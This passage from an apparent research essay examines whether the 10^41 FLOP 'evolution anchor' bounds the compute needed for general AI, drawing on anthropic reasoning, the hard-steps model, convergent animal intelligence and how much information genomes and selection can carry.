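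Sempere cares about this because he finds the evolution anchor persuasive as an upper bound on the computation needed for general intelligence. He thinks rerunning evolution would very probably produce something as intelligent as a human. Leaving out the environment's computation could make the bound too low. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed his post, remarked that an extra 10% would be lost in the general uncertainty, but omitting a factor of ten would be a mistake, and omitting a factor of 10^10 would be a disaster.

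Cotra expected an environment to take much less computation to run than the agent in it. This is plausible for an agent that works with text or mathematics, but less so for a rerun of evolution, which Shulman and Bostrom had considered. Evolution took place in a real environment that didn't have to be simulated, and they agree that simulating one down to the smallest particles would be utterly infeasible. But they doubt that a copy of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning directly, and testing an animal's abilities might take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for its whole life.

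Giving the simulated environment as much computation as the brains, 10^25 FLOP per second, would only double the total. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each 10-metre by 10-metre square would get roughly 2 × 10^12 FLOP per second, four times what Minecraft needs. That should be enough for fairly detailed physics, though neighbouring squares would have to exchange information constantly, which would slow the simulation down.

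The same budget, divided among 10^21 worms, would provide only 10,000 FLOP per second for each worm's surroundings. Giving every worm its own copy of Minecraft would raise the total to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP. Simulating the environment could therefore add little to the total or multiply it by tens of millions, depending on whether the smallest animals need a detailed world. Intelligence also might not evolve in an environment that takes little computation to simulate.

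### Ceilings from energy and atoms

In a follow-up report, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to quantify Sempere's objection but say they made little headway. They instead collected the published criticisms of the anchor, with an estimate of how much each would change it, and developed one alternative method, which starts from energy.

Computation uses energy, so the limited energy available to life on Earth limits how much computation evolution could have used. Landauer's principle sets the least energy that an ordinary computer must use to erase one bit, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. The researcher Ege Erdil had used this limit to convert the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun into a maximum amount of computation. Brains and bodies are far less efficient than this limit, so Ahuja and Schmidt converted the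 energy at the efficiency of the human brain, which gave a ceiling of 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and at that of the whole human body, which gave 2 × 10^40. Both are four to six orders of magnitude below Erdil's figure and slightly below Cotra's 10^41. Ahuja and Schmidt still consider these ceilings cautious, because most organisms probably process information less efficiently than people do.

These ceilings seem too low to include all the sunlight. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts would use about 10^27 joules to reach 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and the Earth receives that much energy from the Sun in roughly two centuries. At the same efficiency, 600 million years of sunlight would allow about 10^47 FLOP. The lower ceilings must therefore be based on a tiny share of that energy, and their reliability depends on the reason for choosing that share. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as a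 draft that they had not fully fact-checked, and it shouldn't replace Cotra's number.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that there is no good reason to count only neurons. The brain's computation has a special place within one lifetime because the brain is what improves, but evolution improves the genome. A neuron's activity matters there only if it affects the animal's survival or reproduction, and so does the activity of the heart, the gut and the weather. The essay therefore counts atoms. It assumes 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, and a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment. With one calculation per atom per second over 10^16 seconds, it arrives at 10^70, but those inputs multiply to 10^60, which is still 10^19 times the evolution anchor. One calculation per second is also extremely low, as the essay acknowledges, since programs that simulate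 molecules usually advance by about 10^-15 seconds at a time.

The argument about neurons is sound within its limits, but a count of atoms gives an estimate of the computation needed to copy nature exactly. An engineer who wanted intelligence would not need to simulate a gut if a simple rule for hunger produced the same behaviour. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* finds little reason to think that anyone will need as much computation as its upper bound.

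### How far away 10^41 FLOP is

The largest published estimate for a single training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in September 2025, and runs in 2026 have probably passed it. That is 500 times the computation of a human lifetime on Cotra's figures, half of what she first thought the lifetime hypothesis would require, and about as much as evolution used in 50 seconds.

| Estimate | What it counts | Total FLOP |
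|---|---|---|
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | One human brain for 32 years | 10^24, raised to 10^27 and then 10^28 |
| Largest published training estimate, September 2025 | One AI training run | 5 × 10^26 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt's ceilings | Energy, converted at the efficiency of a human body or brain | 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 |
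| Shulman and Bostrom | 10^25 simulated neurons for a billion years | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 (their inputs give 3 × 10^41 at the low end) |
| *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* | Atoms in living things and their surroundings | 10^70 (its inputs give 10^60) |

The evolution anchor is 2 × 10^14 times larger than that training run. The largest runs have been growing about fivefold a year, which would close the gap in a little over 20 years, because 5^20 is about 10^14. At 3.6 times a year, a more conservative estimate based on data from Epoch AI, it would take almost 26. At either rate, the gap would close within the careers of people who work on AI now.

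A run of 10^41 FLOP is infeasible because of the energy it would need. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs up to about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training and draws about 700 watts, which works out to a little over 10^12 FLOP per joule. Newer chips are a few times more efficient, but cooling and idle time offset part of the gain. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, the run would take 10^29 joules. The world uses about 6 × 10^20 joules a year, including fuel for cars and heating, so the run would use as much energy as the world does in about 170 million years at the present rate.

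More efficient chips would reduce the energy needed, but not enough to make the run feasible. Even at the brain's efficiency, about 50 times that of the H100, the run would take more than three million years of world energy use. Finishing it in one year with a tenth of the world's energy would require about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP per joule. That exceeds Landauer's limit at room temperature, even if each operation erased only one bit.

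This much computation would also be unaffordable. In 2020, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so 10^41 FLOP would have cost 10^24 dollars, or roughly ten billion years of the world's present economic output. Much of the recent growth in training runs has come from companies spending more, and they can't keep multiplying their budgets for another two decades. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* explains that Cotra's model limited spending on one project to 1% of US economic output and the eventual fall in the price of computation to a factor of a million. The model also limited how far better algorithms could reduce the requirement, to a factor of 100,000 for the evolution anchor. With these limits, the evolution hypothesis on its own doesn't reach a 50% chance of affordable transformative AI until around 2090, and then stays near 50%.

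Sceptics therefore have good reason to say that nobody will pay for 10^41 FLOP within the timeframe of any research plan, but it is much less clear that a system learning from scratch would need that many.

### Yudkowsky's objection to biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, thinks the computation needed can't be estimated this way. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue, begins with a real forecast from 1988. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a human brain performs 10^13 operations per second, extended the trend in computer speeds, and predicted human-level AI for about 2010. In 2008, two years early, supercomputers reached the speed he had projected, but human-level AI did not follow.

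Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power building one takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate the first, but he knew almost nothing about the third, which was enough to spoil his forecast. Yudkowsky is confident that, with enough understanding, people could build a mind as capable as a human one using less computation than the brain does. Neurons are slow and noisy, and the brain compensates by running enormous numbers of them in parallel. A computer can do a billion steps in sequence in the time a neuron takes to do a few hundred at most, and some tasks need far less computation when done in sequence.

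He makes the same point with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. We can see that this comparison is silly because we know how differently brains and chips use power. We don't know how the brain uses computation or how a future AI will, so we can't use one to predict how much the other will need. Astral Codex Ten applies the argument directly to the evolution anchor. Scientists experimenting in a laboratory and worms eating each other are such different ways of designing something that we can infer little about how much computation one needs from how much the other needs.

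One answer is that Cotra's model already includes progress in algorithms, which she expected to halve the computation needed every two to three years. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky replies that new ideas don't reduce the computation needed at a steady rate. If they did, the methods of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power, and he thinks they obviously couldn't.

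Astral Codex Ten reprints several reader responses. Carl Shulman, co-author of the earlier estimate, argues that growth in computing power has driven most progress in AI, partly because researchers find better methods once they have the machines to test them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offers evidence from chess for the importance of both hardware and software. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the winner's costs by far more than 1,000 times. Hardware mattered more by that measure, but software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, which the old programs could not reach with any amount of computing power.

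Mark Xu explains this pattern by suggesting that more computation improves each method only within a certain range, and that much of the value of a new method is a wider range. If he is right, whether a given amount of computation is enough depends on the method that uses it. An RL algorithm that stops improving at 10^30 FLOP would not reach general intelligence at 10^41, even if evolution did. Charlie Steiner, another reader, thinks advances in software could change the hardware requirement by more than 20 orders of magnitude, which is more than the gap between the lifetime and evolution anchors.

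The most convincing defence treats the anchors only as upper limits. Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the theory of AI alignment, says that Shulman and Xu's picture would justify this. If biology uses the best possible method, machines will match it once they have as much computation, and if it uses a worse one, they will match it sooner. This assumes that researchers will have found a method at least as good as evolution's by the time they can afford the computation. The assumption is reasonable for a literal rerun of evolution, provided that the environment is good enough and our own evolution wasn't unusually lucky.

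Sceptics need a lower limit on the computation required, so an upper limit doesn't help their case, and one that is out of reach does little for the optimists either. Astral Codex Ten reports that Yudkowsky, with some embarrassment, suggests that training needs an amount of computation somewhere between that of evolution and that of a human childhood, and that new ideas should move the figure towards childhood. This is plausible, but it doesn't narrow the range of 17 orders of magnitude between the two.

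### What became of Cotra's forecast

Cotra's full forecast put the median date for transformative AI at about 2052. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, reports that she had moved her estimate up to 2040 by 2022. The review also misstates the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP. Her estimates of spending and of the price of computation held up well. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress. She expected it to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but later data suggested that efficiency roughly tripled each year. She had relied mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, and had written that she had done "very little research" on the subject. When John Crox put the newer numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the forecast for human-level AI moved to 2030.

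Astral Codex Ten argues that progress so far has been smooth and measurable, without the upheaval that Yudkowsky expected to make such calculations useless. This supports Cotra's general approach but provides little evidence about her estimate of evolution's computation. Her forecast barely changes if every anchor is removed except the one based on a brain-sized network that learns tasks lasting hours or days. The faster progress also doesn't show that learning from scratch takes less computation than she thought, because the language models behind most of it began by learning from human text.

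## What our own existence can show about the difficulty of evolving intelligence

Treating 10^41 FLOP as an upper limit assumes that Earth wasn't unusually lucky. If the same process usually produces nothing more intelligent than a worm, rerunning it on a computer would usually fail to produce general intelligence. Earth's success can't rule this out because of the selection effect. Intelligent observers find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved, however rare those planets are.

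Suppose that animals with nervous systems arise on a billion planets, that the brains on each planet perform 10^41 FLOP in total, and that only one planet produces a species like ours. Scientists there add up the computation in their planet's history and get 10^41 FLOP. Rerunning evolution until it produced such a species again would take a billion attempts on average, or 10^50 FLOP. If all billion planets had produced such a species, the scientists on each would have got the same 10^41 FLOP.

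Luck affects this estimate only if it came after the first neurons. The estimate counts only the computation done by brains, so planets where life never began add nothing to it. Even if the origin of life was extremely unlikely, a rerun that starts with simple nervous systems would need no more computation.

### Two ways to reason from our existence

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments. The general one is that engineers can match blind evolution by some method or other. The narrower one is that they will succeed by running an evolutionary search on fast enough computers. Both arguments assume that intelligence wasn't hard for evolution to produce. To test this assumption, Shulman and Bostrom compare two extreme possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains,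 and most planets with life evolve human-level intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life does.

Whether our existence favours either possibility depends on an unsettled philosophical question, which a coin toss can illustrate. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room, and you are one of them.

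Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, here everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then find that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because heads puts everyone in those rooms and tails puts only one person in a hundred there. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more observers, so you start out thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then brings the odds back to even.

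Under self-sampling, the selection effect applies in full. If the group we treat ourselves as sampled from is all evolved intelligent beings, our existence is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve.

Self-indication gives almost the opposite answer. Easy evolution would produce 10^1000 times as many planets like ours, so someone who began undecided should consider it 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all the other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, they should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution is not hard. However, we arrived late in our planet's history and see no aliens, which would be unusual if intelligence appeared quickly everywhere. Self-indication therefore doesn't favour the easiest evolution imaginable, and intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer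 than once per solar system.

Self-indication deserves some suspicion because it settles a biological question using so little biological evidence. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world containing infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in such a world. Defenders of self-indication accept such results, but many people will want a conclusion that depends more on evidence.

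Without the self-indication assumption, we need evidence that could have been different even given that we exist. Echolocation is an example, because human intelligence doesn't require it. If we thought it equally likely that 1% or 100% of planets like ours had echolocating animals, finding them here would make the 100% figure 100 times as likely as the 1% figure. For intelligence, Shulman and Bostrom find such evidence in the timing of evolution's main steps and in the clever animals outside our ancestry.

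### The hard-steps model

The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the argument from timing in 1983. Human beings appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and complex life probably has only about another billion years before the brightening Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. The time we took to evolve is therefore similar to the total time the Earth stays habitable, which is odd because the first seems to depend on biology and the second on the Sun. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually takes much longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence is rare.

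*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) uses radioactive half-lives to defend the assumption that unrelated timescales seldom coincide. Of about 3,000 kinds of atomic nucleus, only 38, or 1.3%, have half-lives between a tenth of a year and ten years. The argument works for half-lives, which have nothing to do with the length of a year, but evolution may depend more on the planet where it happens.

In Carter's model, a lifeless planet must pass through a few hard steps, in order, before it has intelligent observers. Once one step has happened, the next has a constant chance of happening each year, so small that the step would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. The model treats the rest of evolution as quick by comparison.

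A very rare event is about equally likely to fall anywhere in the available time. If n of them all fall within a window of T years, their dates are therefore spread like n points dropped at random on a line. The points divide the line into n + 1 pieces, which have the same average length:

average time for each step, given success = T / (n + 1)

The habitable time left after the last step has the same average length as each step. With a window of 5 billion years and four hard steps, each step takes 1 billion years on average. The last one comes after about 4 billion years and leaves about 1 billion, which is fairly close to Earth's history.

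The steps take this long on successful planets however hard they are. If each would normally take 50 billion years, about one planet in 260,000 completes all four in time. If each would normally take 5,000 billion years, only about one in 24 trillion does. On the successful planets, the steps happen at almost the same average dates in both cases, so we can't tell from the fossil record which case applies to Earth. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) explains that observers can exist only where the slow steps happened early enough, so the early appearance of life doesn't measure how easily life begins.

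We can still use the dates to estimate the number of hard steps. Carter assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for about 10 billion years, which suggested one or two. Later climate models gave a shorter habitable period, which implies more steps, and Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) proposed five or six. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years remaining, only 21% of planets where intelligence evolved would have reached it as early as Earth did. Selection effects therefore can't have hidden hundreds of lucky accelerations spread through Earth's history.

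Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were four hard steps in 5 billion years, the chance that the last two came within 6 million years of each other would be about 0.5%. But this inference doesn't limit how lucky we were, because the model allows for one hard step in that period, and a single step can be arbitrarily improbable.

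### How hard the steps were

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues tried to estimate the difficulty of four steps: the origins of life, of complex cells (eukaryotes), of sexual reproduction and of human intelligence. They began by assuming almost nothing about the average wait for each step, which could be anything from the doubling time of fast-growing bacteria to 10^19 years, with each factor of ten equally likely. They then took account of the dates in the fossil record, correcting for the fact that nobody would exist to see a record in which a step had failed.

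Before considering the dates, the researchers gave 18% weight to rates at which an Earth-like planet would have more than a 1% chance of completing all four steps in time. After considering the dates, they gave those rates 0.03%. The dates count strongly against very fast steps, which would have happened sooner, but they fit very slow steps about as well as moderately slow ones. The result depends heavily on how slow the researchers allowed the steps to be. In a three-step version, they would have had to rule out average waits above about 40 billion years to give even 10% weight to rates with a better than 10% chance of success. They consider such a low limit unrealistic, since a step that needs many accidents to coincide could take almost any length of time. That is a good reason to be uncertain, but the extreme improbabilities come mainly from the starting assumption about the rates. Adopting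 the self-indication assumption would reverse the result.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. In their view, the timing of our evolution depended on when Earth became habitable for us. People can live permanently only where there is at least 53–59% as much oxygen as in today's air at sea level, and the atmosphere has stayed at or above that level only for about the last 400 million years. Earth has therefore been suitable for us for only the last 9% or so of its history, which could explain why we evolved so late even if no step was improbable.

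Supporters of the hard-steps hypothesis usually look for events that happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that an easy step can also look unique if the first species to take it left no room for others, or if the others died out without a trace. For example, biologists widely believed that a complex cell had only once turned a captured bacterium into a light-harvesting structure like those in algae and plants. They now know that an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago, with a different lineage of bacteria. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if a similar group had died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have found out about it.

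Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a similar objection by assuming that two of the steps became possible only after oxygen levels rose. Their analysis still put over 60% of the probability on rates that gave intelligence less than a one-in-10^12 chance of evolving, again because the starting assumption allowed for extremely slow steps. An environmental delay removes one reason to believe in hard steps, but they may have existed anyway.

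In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) keeps the model and adds such delays. He puts roughly half a billion years between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the rise of oxygen in the air, and more than a billion between the first complex cells and a world of large animals. Subtracting 1.5 billion years from a window of 5 billion leaves 3.5 billion to divide among the hard steps and the time left at the end. If that remaining time is about 1 billion years, this suggests two or three hard steps, which is also what Watson finds.

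Astronomers may be able to test these ideas. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets, while Watson expects that a search will probably find none. But Watson's main candidates for hard steps, photosynthesis and complex cells, evolved long before the first neurons, as did three of the four steps that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues analysed. Even clear results from telescopes might therefore reveal little about how hard it was to evolve human brains from simple ones.

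### Octopuses, crows and dolphins

The best evidence about that later stretch comes from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop similar abilities independently. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still developed good memories, visual communication and tool use. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, yet a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom also cite elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, and dolphins.

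These lineages are outside our own ancestry, so our existence doesn't guarantee that we would find intelligence in them. If octopus-like intelligence took 560 billion years to evolve on average, the chance of a second case within the 560 million years since that common ancestor would be about 0.1%. Because there are several separate cases, it is very unlikely that the evolution of a crow's or an octopus's brain from that worm's nervous system depended on extraordinary luck.

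In a set of slides, Shulman lists three explanations that remain. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist. It may be easy to reach the level of a crow or chimpanzee but hard to go further. Or our worm-like ancestor may have had an unusually good design for a nervous system, one that later evolution could easily extend. Such an advantage could be hard to notice. Eyes, for example, developed in many lineages, but all rely on light-sensitive proteins and some regulatory genes that the common ancestor already had. On most planets, a less promising type of nervous system might appear first and prevent a better one from evolving.

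We have no second example of the last stretch, from animals like these to people. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe a theory in which human language depends on an ability to join two items into a unit, and then to join that unit to others. If this ability required a particular combination of genetic changes that were useless separately, its evolution could have been extremely unlikely. Other researchers think language developed gradually under natural selection, much as eyes did. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers the genetic code and symbolic language as possible bottlenecks. Carter originally suggested a very similar pair, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain.

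Mills and colleagues reply that most of the abilities behind human technology, including communication, abstraction and passing on what one has learned, also exist in other animals. They also suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our close relatives, and that our species may have driven the others to extinction. Shulman and Bostrom similarly expect the first technological species on a planet to prevent others from appearing. If so, we would be the only technological species whether the last steps to our level of intelligence were easy or hard, so the lack of a second example is little evidence of how hard they were.

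### How far the estimate should move

We can correct the estimate by dividing it by q, the chance that a planet with simple nervous systems produces something like us. Rerunning evolution from that point would then take an expected 10^41 / q FLOP, assuming that failed attempts use as much compute as successful ones. Under self-sampling, our existence alone puts no lower limit on q, so 10^41 FLOP is no longer a reliable upper limit. Under self-indication, the figure should rise by some orders of magnitude at most.

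Convergent evolution removes most of the reason to increase the figure greatly for the steps between early nervous systems and clever animals. It is still compatible with a tenfold or hundredfold increase, and a rare design in the common ancestor could require a larger one. Hard steps before the first neurons don't change the figure. The wait for oxygen might lower it slightly. The atmosphere became suitable for people about 200 million years after the first nervous systems, so removing that whole period would cut the total by only a third.

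If evolving language was an unlikely step, there is no clear limit to how much it could raise the compute estimate. But the increase would be smaller than the odds of language evolving on a given planet suggest, because a programmer can save a simulation partway through and rerun only the unlikely part. Suppose each run of the last 6 million years had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. Rerunning the whole simulation until it worked would take 10^44 FLOP on average. Repeating only those 6 million years, about 1% of the time since the first neurons, would bring the total to about 10^42. The most useful discovery would be that language evolved twice, perhaps separately in Neanderthals and in our own species. But that would be hard to prove, because such close relatives may have inherited it from the same ancestor.

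## How much of evolution's work a learning system would have to repeat

Even if evolution on Earth wasn't unusually lucky, a system learning from scratch would need 10^41 FLOP only if it had to repeat most of what animal brains did. Nearly everything those brains learned was lost when the animals died. Before culture, a generation could pass on very little except its genes, and genes hold little information.

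### What a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 base pairs. Each has four possibilities and so takes 2 bits to record, which means the genome can hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compares a figure of this size with the wiring of the brain, assuming 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections. Identifying the neuron at the end of a connection takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every base pair described wiring. Zador says the gap is a factor of a million or more, slightly above what his own numbers give.

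A genome has room to list every connection in a very small brain. A table of all possible connections among the 302 neurons of the nematode C. elegans would take about 9 × 10^4 bits, and its genome can hold 2 × 10^8. In a mammal, however, genes can only supply rules for wiring. A very short rule can cover a huge brain, as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size.

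Zador argues that animals can do so much so early because of these inherited rules, and that undiscovered learning algorithms are a less likely explanation. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth, and colts walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. Inherited wiring can also prepare an animal to learn. A young rat maps its surroundings the first time it explores outside the nest. The tendency to make such maps is innate, but the rat has to learn their contents.

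On this view, training a neural network from random settings does the work of both evolution and childhood, so a learner starting from scratch has to find whatever useful information the genome contains. The 750 megabytes are an upper limit on that information, since many genes have little to do with the brain. A genome's size is also a poor guide to what it can build. The mouse genome is about as large as ours, and one lungfish species has a genome more than 40 times larger.

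### Compressed networks

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), Zador and his colleagues later tested whether a small "genome" could describe a working neural network. The genome was a small network that generated the connections of a large one. Every neuron in the large network had a label made of 0s and 1s, and the small network took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, and then used the small one to rebuild the large one. They repeated this cycle hundreds of times.

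The rebuilt networks performed well before any further training:

| Image task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

An untrained network with random connections scores about 10% on both tasks. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500 times still started out playing almost as well as a fully trained one.

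These results support only part of Zador's argument. They show that a short description can encode a skill, but give mixed evidence that it can encode an ability to learn. The compressed networks started at a higher level, but on the photographs they then improved no faster than a random network that had reached the same level. A network built for handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a random one. Compression helped more when the tasks shared useful features. For example, a simulated cheetah with compressed wiring adapted to stronger gravity much faster than one with an ordinary trained network, which had learned odd tricks such as sliding on its chin.

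More recently, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) trained the small network directly and used it to generate the links between modules of a larger memory network. One task was to say whether the last several digits in a string of 0s and 1s added up to an odd or even number. The method needed orders of magnitude fewer trained parameters (adjustable numbers) than training the links themselves, and that count stayed nearly constant as the task got harder. However, the researchers measured efficiency as task difficulty divided by the number of trained parameters, which leaves out the computation used in training.

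Neither experiment shows that a genome-like description can be found with little computation. Shuvaev and colleagues had to train the large network before they could compress it, and both teams used calculus to work out how to change each parameter, which natural selection can't do. The compression was also far less than the 600,000-fold difference between the brain's wiring and the genome.

### What newborns can do without training

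Controlled-rearing experiments show more directly how much animals inherit, because the experimenter decides everything the animal sees. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, describe an earlier study of 35 chicks that hatched in darkness and then lived alone in chambers with screens on two opposite walls. For the first week, they saw only one object, a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, that object appeared on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other. Chicks tend to stay near the first object they see, so the time they spent near each screen showed whether they recognised it. The tests covered the familiar range of viewpoints and 11 new ones, and the chicks recognised the object from all the new ones. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying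 the emergence of invariant object recognition*, report that even three still images of an object, taken 15 degrees apart, were enough.

Pandey and colleagues found that neural networks could learn a similar ability from the same surroundings, so this result is weaker evidence for built-in knowledge of objects than it looks. They built a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded 10,000 images from the viewpoint of an agent moving around in it, and trained networks on those images alone. The networks also learned to recognise the object from new viewpoints. A follow-up, *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025), used transformers, a type of network with no built-in assumption that neighbouring parts of an image belong together. Before training, the transformers grouped objects by colour. After seeing 80,000 images from a chamber with one rotating object, they grouped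 new objects by shape. This ability didn't develop when the researchers restricted where the agent could look or move.

The networks had help that the chicks did not. In the 2024 study, a separate program learned from labelled test images how to read the networks' answers, and the 2025 study initially relied on people to choose ways of altering the images. The chicks also knew, without being taught, to stay near the first object they saw. Still, the comparison shows that fast learning from a narrow range of images isn't proof of innate knowledge. Chicks have limits too. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports three experiments in which chicks could recognise objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

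Human babies can't be raised this way, so researchers test them as soon after birth as possible. In 1975, Carolyn Goren and colleagues moved patterns slowly in front of 40 babies whose median age was nine minutes. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a simple drawing of a face than to follow a scrambled one. Zador cites a similar result in monkeys, which preferred faces the first time they saw any. Such a preference could require very little genetic information, yet it would direct a baby's attention to the people it needs to learn from.

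Innate structure therefore seems to matter more for some abilities than for others. Experience can apparently supply much of object recognition, while a deer mouse seems to rely on inherited information to dig its species' style of burrow. A machine may not need most information of that kind, since general intelligence doesn't require digging a particular style of burrow.

### The genome anchor

If the genome contains the important results of evolution, we might be able to use its size to estimate how much a machine has to learn. Cotra's genome anchor, another of her six hypotheses, is based on this idea. It assumes a model that has as many parameters as the genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10^8, and performs about 10^16 FLOP per second. It also assumes that each training example would last between one and 32 years of the model's experience, because it took about a generation for an animal's success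 to affect evolution. The median estimate is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which is roughly enough for two billion training examples of five years each and is 30 million times less than the evolution anchor.

Cotra gave the hypothesis a weight of only 10%. She strongly doubted that researchers could soon design a genome-like model. Ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter at each step, while a genome-like one would need millions. Designers would have to work out how a small set of numbers should unfold into a large brain, which would take far more knowledge than training an ordinary network. Even if they found such a scheme, nobody knew whether existing training methods could search it effectively.

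She found another interpretation more plausible. Researchers might train an ordinary large network mostly on short tasks, and use the size of the genome only to estimate how many long ones it needed. But she thought either interpretation should already have produced better results in meta-learning. Her example was a model a tenth the size of a mouse brain that could pick up new video games as well as a person. By the usual estimate for a network of that size, training it would have cost about $200 million in 2020. If only as many parameters as the mouse genome has bytes mattered, with one hour-long example for each, the cost would have been

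10^11 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds × 7.5 × 10^8 examples = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP

or about $2.25 million. Researchers had tried to build systems that learned complex games within minutes and had not succeeded, so she took this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

The failure of smaller attempts is weaker evidence than it seems, because a proper test of the prediction would have needed a run larger than AlphaStar's, devoted to meta-learning and with suitable games. A more basic problem with using the size of the genome to estimate how much of evolution's work must be repeated is that even a small amount of information can take an enormous amount of search to find, as with the 40-bit solution to the 20-step combination lock.

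### How much selection can learn in a generation

Evolution found this information slowly, partly because selection provides so little of it. If organisms reproduce asexually and each has two offspring, of which only the fitter survives, selection provides at most 1 bit per generation, because it picks one of two options. With a million offspring and one survivor, the maximum is about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000). The actual gain is much smaller because many deaths are due to luck.

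At one generation a year and 1 bit per generation, a lineage would have gained at most 6 × 10^8 bits since the first neurons. That is 75 megabytes, a tenth of what the human genome can hold.

Sex raises the limit considerably because a descendant can inherit two useful mutations that arose in different individuals. Without sex, the descendants of those individuals compete, and one mutation is usually lost. In a large population, selection acts on many individuals in each generation, and sex allows many of the results to accumulate in the same genomes.

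David MacKay works out the difference in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). He imagines a genome of G bits, each either good or bad, and defines fitness as the number of good bits. Children inherit each bit at random from one parent or the other, and the fitter half of them survive. The number of good bits typically varies between individuals by an amount proportional to √G, so keeping the fitter half can raise the average by a similar amount:

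- without sex: about 1 bit per generation
- with sex: up to roughly √G bits per generation

For a genome of 6 × 10^9 bits, √G is about 77,000. Real populations would gain far less, because many stretches of DNA have little effect on fitness, genes affect one another, and a change that helps in one century may do harm in the next. But the calculation shows that evolution isn't generally limited to 1 bit per generation.

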